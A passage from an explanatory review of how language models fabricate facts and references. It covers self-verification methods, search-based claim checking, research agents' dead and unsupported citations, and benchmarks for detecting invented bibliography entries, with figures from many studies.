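The revised answers were often shorter, with high precision but much lower recall. The method also mostly deleted things in the original biographies, and deletions lower a score that rewards coverage. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, preferred the 70B model's revised answer to its ordinary one in only 31% to 39% of comparisons. The 8B model's results were much worse, perhaps because a small model carries out the steps badly. The researchers adapted someone else's version of the method, which may also have performed differently from the original.

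Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found larger benefits, mostly on reasoning problems. Averaged over several models, chain-of-verification raised accuracy on six of seven tests and lowered it by 1.4 points on common-sense questions. The biggest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, although the paper gives it as 18.9 points in one place and 23.2 in another. The average GPQA score before checking was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. The first answers may therefore have been losing marks for something other than a lack of knowledge, such as their format.

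Tie and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check a pool of right and wrong answers, apparently from several models. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. We can estimate the overall effect by applying each test's rates to Claude's own accuracy on that test.

| Test | Claude's accuracy before checking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Estimated net gain per 100 questions |
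|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 19 |
| AQUA, maths | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| HotpotQA, general knowledge | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 0 |

On HotpotQA, the method would correct about 6 answers in 100 and spoil about 6, because Claude was usually right to begin with.

One way around this is to train the model to check itself and to decline when the check fails. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, had models answer a trivia question, independently answer a related verification question, and then answer the original question again. The model learned to decline when its two answers to the original question disagreed. The training skipped the wrong answers in these examples, so that the model would learn to check without also learning the false facts.

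For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 9.7% of questions and right answers from 77.0% to 74.3%. Declining to answer whenever repeated answers disagreed did almost as well, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right. The difference was larger for Llama 3.1 8B. Declining on disagreement left only 2.1% wrong but cut right answers from 79.9% to 58.4%, while the trained version got 75.0% right and 10.1% wrong.

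### Do reasoning models fabricate less?

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they reply, in which they may draft, question and change an answer. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, teaches such models to "recognize their mistakes". This resembles the joint version of chain-of-verification more than the factored one, because the first attempt stays in the model's context while the model reconsiders it. The training may compensate for this, so measurements are needed to show whether these models fabricate less.

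The clearest comparison uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with web search turned off. The figures below are from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published results, and appear to come originally from OpenAI's report on GPT-5. The last column is the remainder, presumably questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Reasons first | Right | Wrong | Declined |
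|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5's thinking version made somewhat fewer errors than its main version, but it still got two in five questions wrong. The error rates of the two small models differed far more, although both models reason before answering and both got just under a quarter of the questions right. One guessed at nearly everything else. The other declined to answer about half of the questions, so it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

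Other tests also suggest that declining to answer greatly affects the error rate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers that fitted the subject 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30.0% of questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on its difficult questions, 39% each, with "hallucination rates" of 81% and 64%. These rates seem to be shares of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, since as shares of all questions they would add up to more than 100% with the accuracy. If so, GPT-5 answered about half of all the questions wrongly, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%, answered about 22% wrongly.

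Newer models answer more factual questions correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.8% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly. The number of wrong answers depends on how often it guesses on the remaining 29%.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, it is better to vary the amount within one model than to compare different models, which also differ in size and training. *HalluWorld* (2026) does this with questions about small artificial environments, where the correct answer is known exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% with the most reasoning. On questions whose correct answer was that nobody could tell, GPT-5.5 did worse with three of its reasoning settings than with no reasoning, and better with one. However, these questions test whether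 a model keeps track of what it has been shown, whereas writing a reference tests what it remembers from training.

Recall seems to benefit less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models fabricated more than ordinary ones on simple tasks and had particular trouble refusing unanswerable questions. Jung and Gonen found a case of this in OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting. When asked directly whether invented events, festivals and similar things existed, the model failed to deny it only 4.7% of the time. When asked where they took place, it answered as if they were real 80.4% of the time. It could usually recognise an invention, and had room in its chain of thought to raise the question, but evidently seldom did so or acted on the answer.

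More reasoning lowered the second figure somewhat, to 67.5% at the medium setting, counting only the runs that reached a final answer. Among models that the study did not class as reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 3.7% of the same questions and Gemma 3 12B on 85.2%, so the type of model predicts little about the failure rate by itself.

The best evidence on answers with citations comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. In the first three subjects, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. Across all four subjects, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. Enabling reasoning reduced errors, but more reasoning effort did not always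 reduce them further. The 60% includes real sources that do not support the claim and, in programming, software functions that do not exist, so it is not a rate of invented references.

Fabrication rates for references alone vary widely between models. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a study of 13 models in which the rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest rate in Naser's test, reasons before it answers. But it also declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, so its low rate may come as much from leaving things out as from any checking it does while reasoning.

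## How does a model check a claim against outside sources?

Without outside sources, a model is worst at checking rare facts, because it has little in memory to compare them with. Software can retrieve text on the subject, so the model can check the claim against that text instead of its memory.

Most claim-checking systems follow roughly the same procedure. They split the text into single claims, write a search query for each, and retrieve passages. A model then judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, or don't address it, and the system revises or deletes any claim that fails.

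### One paragraph through every step

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, gave a model worked examples of checking to imitate, one of them about the nose. Here is a two-sentence version:

> When you sleep, your nose switches nostrils about every 45 minutes. This is the nasal cycle, and it prevents a buildup of mucus.

The text contains three claims: that the nose switches nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this switching is the nasal cycle, and that it prevents a buildup of mucus. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the software must replace "this" and "it" with what they refer to. If the software drops "when you sleep", every later step tests a claim that isn't in the text.

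The model next writes search queries. Gao and colleagues' system writes them directly from the passage, without listing the claims first. Its query about the timing is "How often do your nostrils switch?" This leaves out the 45 minutes, so it doesn't steer the search towards pages that repeat that figure. But it also leaves out sleep, so it may bring back a figure for people who are awake. A model can also miss one of the claims, so Gao and colleagues have it write queries three times and combine the three sets.

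For each query, their software takes five pages from Google Search, slides a four-sentence window down each page, and uses another model to pick the most relevant passage. In the example, the passage cites a small 2016 study that found the switch happens about every two hours on average. The article might give a different figure for sleep a few paragraphs later, but the judging model would not receive it.

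The judging model writes the answer that each text implies, 45 minutes and two hours, and labels them as disagreeing. The claim about mucus is harder to judge because the best passage may explain the nasal cycle without mentioning mucus, in which case it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. RARR's judge can only choose between agreement and disagreement, and the software edits the text only after a disagreement, so a claim may survive because nothing contradicted it. A stricter system that deleted every unsupported claim would lose true ones whenever the search missed the page that supported them.

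Finally, the model changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest alone. Even in the researchers' own demonstration, the corrected sentence goes beyond its evidence, because it has the nose switching every two hours during sleep, while the passage gave an average and did not mention sleep.

The software also rejects any edit of more than 50 characters, or more than half the length of the text, because the model sometimes rewrites a passage to resemble its source. This rule would also stop the model from deleting the 60-character sentence about mucus.

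### How the first systems differed

Gao and colleagues wanted the revised text to agree with its sources and also to stay close to the original. Agreement alone would be a poor target, since an editor could reach 100% by replacing the whole text with a retrieved document. They therefore also score preservation:

preservation = 1 − (single-character edits / characters in the original)

The score cannot go below zero, and it is zero if the revision changes the original intent. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a 128-character text takes seven edits, so preservation is about 0.95. Gao and colleagues avoid calling their method fact-checking, because a claim can agree with a source that is wrong.

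Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed FActScore to measure how factual a text is, not to correct it. A model splits the text, usually a biography, into single facts, and the score is the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The chain-of-verification experiment used this kind of score for Llama 65B's biographies. Using one encyclopedia keeps the standard constant, but a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts as an error.

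FacTool (Chern et al., 2023) checks general knowledge with web search, references with Google Scholar, and code with a Python interpreter.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the work to the model. The model answers a question, then criticises its answer while querying a search engine and writes a new one, for up to three rounds. The first answer stays in the model's context throughout, as in the joint version of chain-of-verification.

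The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, rates long answers claim by claim. A language model writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues, who built a competing system for their HalluHard test, point out that SAFE reads only the snippets on a results page. It can therefore miss support that lies in a table or a footnote, or accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to back it.

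### What the search engine adds

A system like CRITIC might improve answers simply because the model gets another try. To test this, Gou and colleagues ran it again with the same prompt but without the search engine, so the model had to write the evidence itself. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, on 500 questions from each of three sets. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts.

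| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Review without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Review with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| text-davinci-003, first answer | 44.2 | 67.4 | 33.7 |
| Review without search | 42.0 | 67.3 | 34.9 |
| Review with search | 50.0 | 72.7 | 38.7 |

Review without search changed the scores by between −2.2 and +3.4 points, much like the unaided reviews in the self-correction dispute. Scores were 1.6 to 8.0 points higher with search than without it. The smallest gain, ChatGPT's on TriviaQA, was eight questions out of 500, on the set where ChatGPT already answered most questions correctly.

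These gains came from very little text. For each search, the software opened only the top result and passed at most 400 characters of it to the model, though the model could search up to seven times.

Searching was less reliable when ChatGPT did it while working out its first answer. Its score on TriviaQA was then 63.7%, well below the 72.9% it reached from memory. Perhaps a model is better at ignoring a useless search result when it already has an answer. Review with search also seems to have turned some right answers into wrong ones. ChatGPT's score on AmbigNQ rose to 62.0% with ordinary review, but to 69.6% when the software sent only the wrong answers for review.

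For maths problems, Gou and colleagues replaced the search engine with a program that ran the model's code. On one set of school problems, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 77.0% without the tool and to 78.2% with it. Outside help mattered much less there, probably because a model can find a calculation mistake by reworking the problem but can't fill in a missing fact by rereading its answer.

### Answering verification questions from documents

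A model can combine chain-of-verification with retrieval by writing the same verification questions but answering them from documents rather than memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) describes such a system for engineers, called CoVe-RAG+, which first appeared at a conference in August 2025.

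The system retrieves engineering standards, design files and reports, and the model drafts an answer from them. It then writes a question about each claim, answers it from the documents, and gives the answer a confidence score. A low score triggers another search and attempt. The system flags any claim it still cannot verify and leaves it to the user. Joseph compares the system with chain-of-verification alone and with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model reads retrieved documents before answering but does not check the result.

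| | Precision | Recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| RAG | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| CoVe-RAG+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

Here, precision and recall describe the answers, not flagged errors. Joseph claims a 28% improvement over both baselines, but that figure fits only the FActScore comparison with chain-of-verification. The gain over RAG is 17%, and that comparison is fairer because both systems read documents.

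More seriously, all three FActScore values in the table are identical to those Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023 for Llama 65B's draft biographies and for the joint and factor-and-revise versions. None of those biographies drew on retrieved documents. Five of the six precision and recall values also appear in the 2023 results, although two-digit numbers are more likely to match by chance. Joseph tested different methods on engineering questions and does not comment on the match. Three identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table is poor evidence until someone explains the match or reproduces the results.

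Joseph also had five mechanical engineers rate 100 answers. For factual accuracy, they gave CoVe-RAG+ 4.6 out of 5 and chain-of-verification 3.8. They did not rate RAG, so their scores can't show whether the verification questions add anything once a model has the documents. All the tests concerned engineering, where official standards settle many questions. Joseph accepts that the system still needs testing in medicine and law. Even in engineering, 8% of the system's mistakes came from outdated standards in the document collection.

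### HalluHard: claims with citations in long conversations

HalluHard is a better guide to what search does for recent models, because it counts wrong references and unsupported claims separately. Fan and colleagues created three-turn conversations by starting with 950 questions and having another model write two follow-ups to each. For law, research and medicine, they sampled 100 conversations per subject and checked up to five claims from each answer.

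Their judge extends SAFE's procedure. After each search, a model decides whether it has enough evidence, with a limit of five searches. The software opens whole web pages and PDFs instead of using only snippets, then selects roughly the 1,500 most relevant words for the judging model. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct in every detail, but the cited paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

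The table gives the results for research questions. A claim can fail on both counts.

| | Reference wrong | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| With web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| With web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the wrong references from both models. It did far less to ensure that the cited works supported the claims, especially with GPT-5.2. Subtracting one column from the other shows that, with search on, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and 22% of Opus's had a correct reference to a work that did not support them.

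Fan and colleagues suggest that much of the difference between the two models comes from the kinds of sources they cited. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many of these are PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often. If so, Claude's failure rate is lower partly because its sources were easier to open. A user who wants the original research might still prefer the papers.

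Search did not reduce failures in every domain. With search, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose slightly on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rose on programming questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, and failure rates rose over the conversation in the subjects that required citations. Zhang, Press and colleagues found similar snowballing within single answers. In programming, the failure rate fell in later turns, perhaps because the questions became narrower.

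In a separate test of 350 short questions, models invented answers about obscure real works more often than about fictitious ones, which they more often declined to discuss. Fan and colleagues think a model has usually picked up a little about an obscure work, just enough to prompt a guess. Models therefore most need to look things up when asked about obscure works, though they may give the least sign of needing to.

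### Do the links in research reports work?

Research agents are systems that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with links to their sources. A dead link in such a report may have expired, or the model may have made it up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate the two cases. It classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

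Across ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had no archived copy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate. It gave 113 links per question, while OpenAI's research agent gave 41, and only 3.5% of the OpenAI agent's links appeared to be invented. None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy. This suggests the models were writing addresses from memory rather than copying them from search results, though each model gave only 300 to 400 links.

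Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds. This is doubtful because the archive does not hold every page, so a link to a real page would count as hallucinated if the archive had missed the page and it had since gone offline.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let them replace the links that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true shares are probably one or two points higher, because the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, and when the researchers opened 600 of those in a browser, 11% were dead. The model also has to act on the program's results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept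 proposing links that the program had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds. Tools also reduce errors in bibliographic records. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) found that a model corrupted 6.7% of entries with web search alone, but none when it could use a database.

### Do the linked pages support the text?

A program that tests links would pass the SimpleQA citation, and any other real page that doesn't support its claim. Onweller and colleagues found that frontier models' links mostly worked, but the linked pages often didn't support the claims. They also tested whether more searching helps, capping tool calls, such as searches, at seven levels from 2 to 150. With GPT-5.4, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 78.6% at 2 calls to 45.9% at 10 and 16.7% at 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At every level, more than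 92% of links worked and led to a page on the right topic.

Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, where a model that has to combine more passages more easily attaches a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but their scoring may contribute. It treats each citation as also covering the uncited sentences before it, so a longer report with sparser citations would score worse even if its facts were right. The scores at two calls may also be based on few citations, because an agent that has hardly searched has little to cite.

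Citations can also go astray as material passes from one part of a system to another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems. In each, one model reads and condenses web pages, another writes notes from the results, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. At each stage, Hirsch and colleagues compared the output with the material that the model had received, and sorted the faults into four types:

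- The material does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The sentence drops the citation altogether.
- The sentence keeps some of the citations it needs but not all.

Cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims in final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit. Models had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9% when they condensed one document at a time, compared with 62.0% when AI-Q's search component summarised all the results of a query together.

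The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, and about 70% of its errors were citation errors. It had material for those sentences but cited it incompletely or not at all. A reader who follows the links can't tell these sentences from invented ones. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model throughout, had a worse problem. About 95% of the errors in its reports were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

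Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other, they gave it extracts from the web pages instead of the notes. On a larger set of questions, each repair raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to nearly 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

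### Why support is harder to check than existence

Software can confirm that a work exists from the record its publisher makes public, but it needs the text to check whether the work supports a claim. In the larger of Rao and colleagues' two tests, websites refused automated requests for between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links, and most of the refusals came from academic publishers and similar sites. When the researchers tried such links in a real browser, 99.7% were live, so almost all of these pages existed even though a program could not read them.

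When a source's text is available, the judging model is often given only part of it. RARR keeps four sentences per query, and CRITIC keeps 400 characters. Onweller and colleagues cut each source to 5,000 characters before checking whether it was on the right topic. One passage can show that a paper supports a claim, but a passage that doesn't support the claim reveals little about whether the rest of the paper does. A sentence may also combine facts from two papers, so that neither paper alone supports the whole sentence.

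The judge is itself a language model and has to decide how much a source may differ from a claim and still support it. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research, which took around ten hours. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and how often three automated judges agreed with the students' joint verdict.

| | Is the reference right? | Does the source support the claim? |
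|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The students found the two questions about equally hard. The three automated judges did as well as a person on references, but all three were worse on support, by 9 to 13 points. With so few claims, the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

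The share of claims that lack support also affects how reliable a judge's flags are. If 10 claims in 100 lack support and the judge misclassifies 12% of both the supported and the unsupported claims, it will flag about 9 unsupported claims and 11 supported ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

Agreement with human judges falls further when the verdict is harder to make. Hirsch and colleagues' judge had to choose among six labels, including one for sentences that needed no citation, and it matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. The judge was GPT-5 mini, which also writes the chapters in MS-Agent, so for that system it was judging its own text, although it now had the sources to check against.

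Even if a judge read every source perfectly, a claim could still match a source that is unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, found no current test that follows a claim "end to end", through its citation, the passage behind it and the reliability of the source.

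## How well do models detect invented references, with and without database access?

Checking that a reference exists requires only its bibliographic record, so a model with access to a good database should do it well. Kim and colleagues tested this with HALLMARK, a benchmark they published in July 2026 and later revised. It has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are correct and 1,490 are bad. Most of the correct entries come from DBLP, an index of computer-science publications, and describe papers from five large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023.

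Kim and colleagues made most of the bad entries by altering real records. They also wrote some by hand to defeat particular checks, took 108 from documented cases, and had language models, mainly GPT-5.1, invent others. The entries cover 14 types of error. Some are easy to spot, such as an author called "John Doe" or a publication date in the future. Others describe an invented paper in plausible detail or credit a real paper to the wrong people or conference, so "bad" covers more than fabricated papers.

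Even the researchers had trouble confirming that a paper didn't exist. They removed any model-invented reference that closely matched a real paper, but a later audit found that 23 of the invented references remaining in the development set described real papers.

Every model received the same instructions, at zero temperature, and judged one entry at a time as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. Without tools, the task closely resembles the direct queries of 2023, except that the model sees the whole entry rather than just a title. The table gives results on the public development set, which has 513 correct entries and 606 bad ones. The models' rates exclude uncertain answers.

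| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Without tools* | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| *With databases* | | |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with a record-matching program | 99.0% | 43.1% |
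| The record-matching program alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| The program first, then Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many bad entries as Sonnet, but it also flagged 70% of the correct ones. Four smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, flagged more than 95% of all entries, so their verdicts did little to separate bad entries from correct ones.

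### Why database lookups raised false alarms

GPT-5.1 could look up each entry up to five times in Crossref (which registers DOIs), OpenAlex (a free index of scholarly works) and arXiv (a preprint site). The lookups raised its detection rate by 13 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 7 points. In runs from the same month, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of correct entries on its own and 43.1% when it could call the record-matching program.

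Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as invented as soon as one search returned no results. But each database covers only part of the literature, and real papers are routinely missing from one or another, so a single empty search doesn't prove that a reference is invented.

To separate this habit from a model's other behavior, Kim and colleagues used ordinary software to search the same three databases for every title. They then applied each of three rules to the same results.

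| Flag an entry if its title is missing from | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three databases | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two of them | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three | 25.1% | 4.9% |

By this test, nearly three-quarters of the correct entries counted as missing from at least one database. Flagging an entry only when all three databases lack its title removes most of the false alarms but also misses three-quarters of the bad entries. Many of the missed entries carry the title of a real paper, so the search finds a match. To catch them, a checker has to compare the authors, venue and year with the matching record. A sounder rule is to flag an entry when every database lacks it or when a record contradicts it, and to leave the rest for a person to check.

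A search can also return nothing because the service refused the request. Semantic Scholar, another free index, rejected the researchers' access key during one of their tests, and OpenAlex began requiring a key in early 2026. Software that treats a refused request as "no such paper" will flag real references as invented whenever a service is unavailable.

Lookups did much less harm on references with cleaner records. Kim and colleagues also tested 341 of the references to journal articles that Walters and Wilder had collected from ChatGPT and traced by hand. GPT-5.1 with the record-matching program caught 97.5% of the bad references in this set and gave no verdict on 22 references. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct ones, compared with 47.0% for the conference papers. The correct references were all to journal articles that the databases held, so the program seldom returned the partial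 matches that had led GPT-5.1 to flag real papers.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a model

Kim and colleagues wrote the record-matching program, bibtex-updater. It compares an entry's fields with records in several databases and marks the entry as verified, bad or uncertain. In the two-stage system, it settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet marked 151 of those as bad and 2 as valid, and left 84 undecided. The 99.0% and 3.7% in the table count the undecided entries as bad.

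Sonnet therefore cleared only two entries. If the program had flagged all 237, the detection rate would have been at least as high and the false-positive rate at most 4.1%. Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5.4 made almost no difference, with a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The program seems to account for most of the performance, especially through how it decides that an entry is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues scored the program alone and counted its undecided cases as bad, it wrongly flagged 14.0% of correct entries, so the two runs must have sorted the doubtful entries differently.

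They also developed the program alongside the benchmark's list of error types. Its tests partly match the errors they planted, so it may do worse on errors they didn't anticipate. They treat its results, and those of the two-stage system, as an upper bound and leave both out of their ranking. On a second public set of 831 entries, the two-stage system again caught 99.0% of the bad ones, but its false-positive rate rose to 5.8%.

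### How many flags would be right

The formula for precision becomes simpler as a ratio of right flags to wrong ones. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

right flags / wrong flags = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

The ratio of right to wrong flags is (*d*/*f*) × *b*/(1 − *b*), where *d* is the share of invented references that are flagged, *f* is the share of real references that are flagged, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all references that are invented. Only *d*/*f* depends on the check. For GPT-5.1, it is 0.837/0.411, or 2.04, without databases and 0.967/0.478, or 2.02, with them. Database access therefore barely changed the model's precision at any base rate. At a base rate of 2%, *b*/(1 − *b*) is about 0.02, so there is about one right flag for every 24 wrong ones.

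The next table applies each check to 1,000 references, 20 of them bad.

| Check | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| The program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

With databases, GPT-5.1 would find two or three more bad references, but somebody would have to check about 66 more good ones. The two-stage system's precision falls from 35% to about 26% if the false-positive rate is taken from the second public set.

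A low false-positive rate isn't enough by itself. A check that tested only whether the DOI worked wrongly flagged 4.3% of correct entries, fewer than Gemini did, but caught just 22% of the bad ones. If 2% of entries were bad, only about 9% of those it flagged would be bad.

The true base rate is uncertain and may be well below 2%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, cite a study of 111 million references that estimated the share of non-existent works in four collections in 2025. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts many social-science papers. If only 0.39% of references were bad, about 2% of Sonnet's flags would be right, and about 9% of the two-stage system's. But the study's estimates leave out real works cited with wrong details, many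 of which HALLMARK counts as bad, so applying HALLMARK's figures requires a base rate that includes them.

If 30% of the references in an unchecked list from a chatbot are bad, then 47% of the references GPT-5.1 flags are bad, compared with 71% for Sonnet. That may be good enough for an author who plans to look up every flagged reference anyway.

### Real papers with a detail changed

GPT-5.1 caught every entry that named a non-existent conference or placeholder authors. It caught only 58% of the titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, and 45% of the real papers credited to the wrong authors. Models differed widely on wrong authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 11% of these entries, Sonnet 4.6 caught 82% and Opus 4.7 caught 94%.

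A reference with swapped authors looks normal because its title, conference and author names are all real. A model without database access can reject it only if it has memorized who wrote that paper.

The same weakness appears with the ChatGPT references, whose errors nobody planted. Sonnet and GPT-5.1 each caught 96% of the wholly invented articles they judged. But of the 12 real articles with wrong authors, GPT-5.1 caught only 3, and Sonnet caught 2 of the 11 it judged. The matching program also caught only 3, because it found the title and then accepted the record without checking the authors again. Another model, Qwen3-235B, caught 11 of the 12, but it also flagged 86% of the correct references.

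Wrong details in references to real works may become more common as models improve. GPT-4 invented fewer works than GPT-3.5 but more often got a detail of a real one wrong. Sonnet caught 94% of the bad references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-5.1 and the matching program also did worse on GPT-4's references.

### Papers newer than the model's training data

A model without database access can't recognize a paper that appeared after its training text was collected. Kim and colleagues assembled another 300 correct entries from 2024 and 2025, along with 148 bad ones, to test how models treat such papers. The table shows the share of correct entries that each model wrongly flagged.

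| Model | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, wrongly flagged 56% of real papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025 as invented. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, wrongly flagged 28% and 57%. A later cutoff helps, but GPT-5.4 still rejected more than a quarter of the papers from 2024, a year its training data covered.

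The two Claude models held steady. They also had the latest training cutoffs in the main comparison, so they may have remembered the papers. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving models the titles and years of 150 real papers and asking for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the model's author list overlapped the true one by at least half. GPT-5.1 recalled none and flagged 92% as hallucinated. Opus recalled 29%, but it accepted 84% of the papers it didn't recall. So remembering authors doesn't explain most of Opus's low false-positive rate, although it could have remembered titles without the names. Sonnet recalled 10% and accepted half of the rest.

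These figures also cast doubt on detecting invented references by asking a model who wrote them. Even Opus failed to identify who wrote seven in ten real papers, so inconsistent answers about a recent title are probably weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

When reminded that its knowledge has a cutoff, GPT-5.1 stopped wrongly flagging recent papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent entries. It did the same for 53% of the older ones. With the same reminder, Sonnet was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of recent entries and 9% of older ones. Database searches can also miss recent papers, since Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add a new preprint.

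### The same model at a later date

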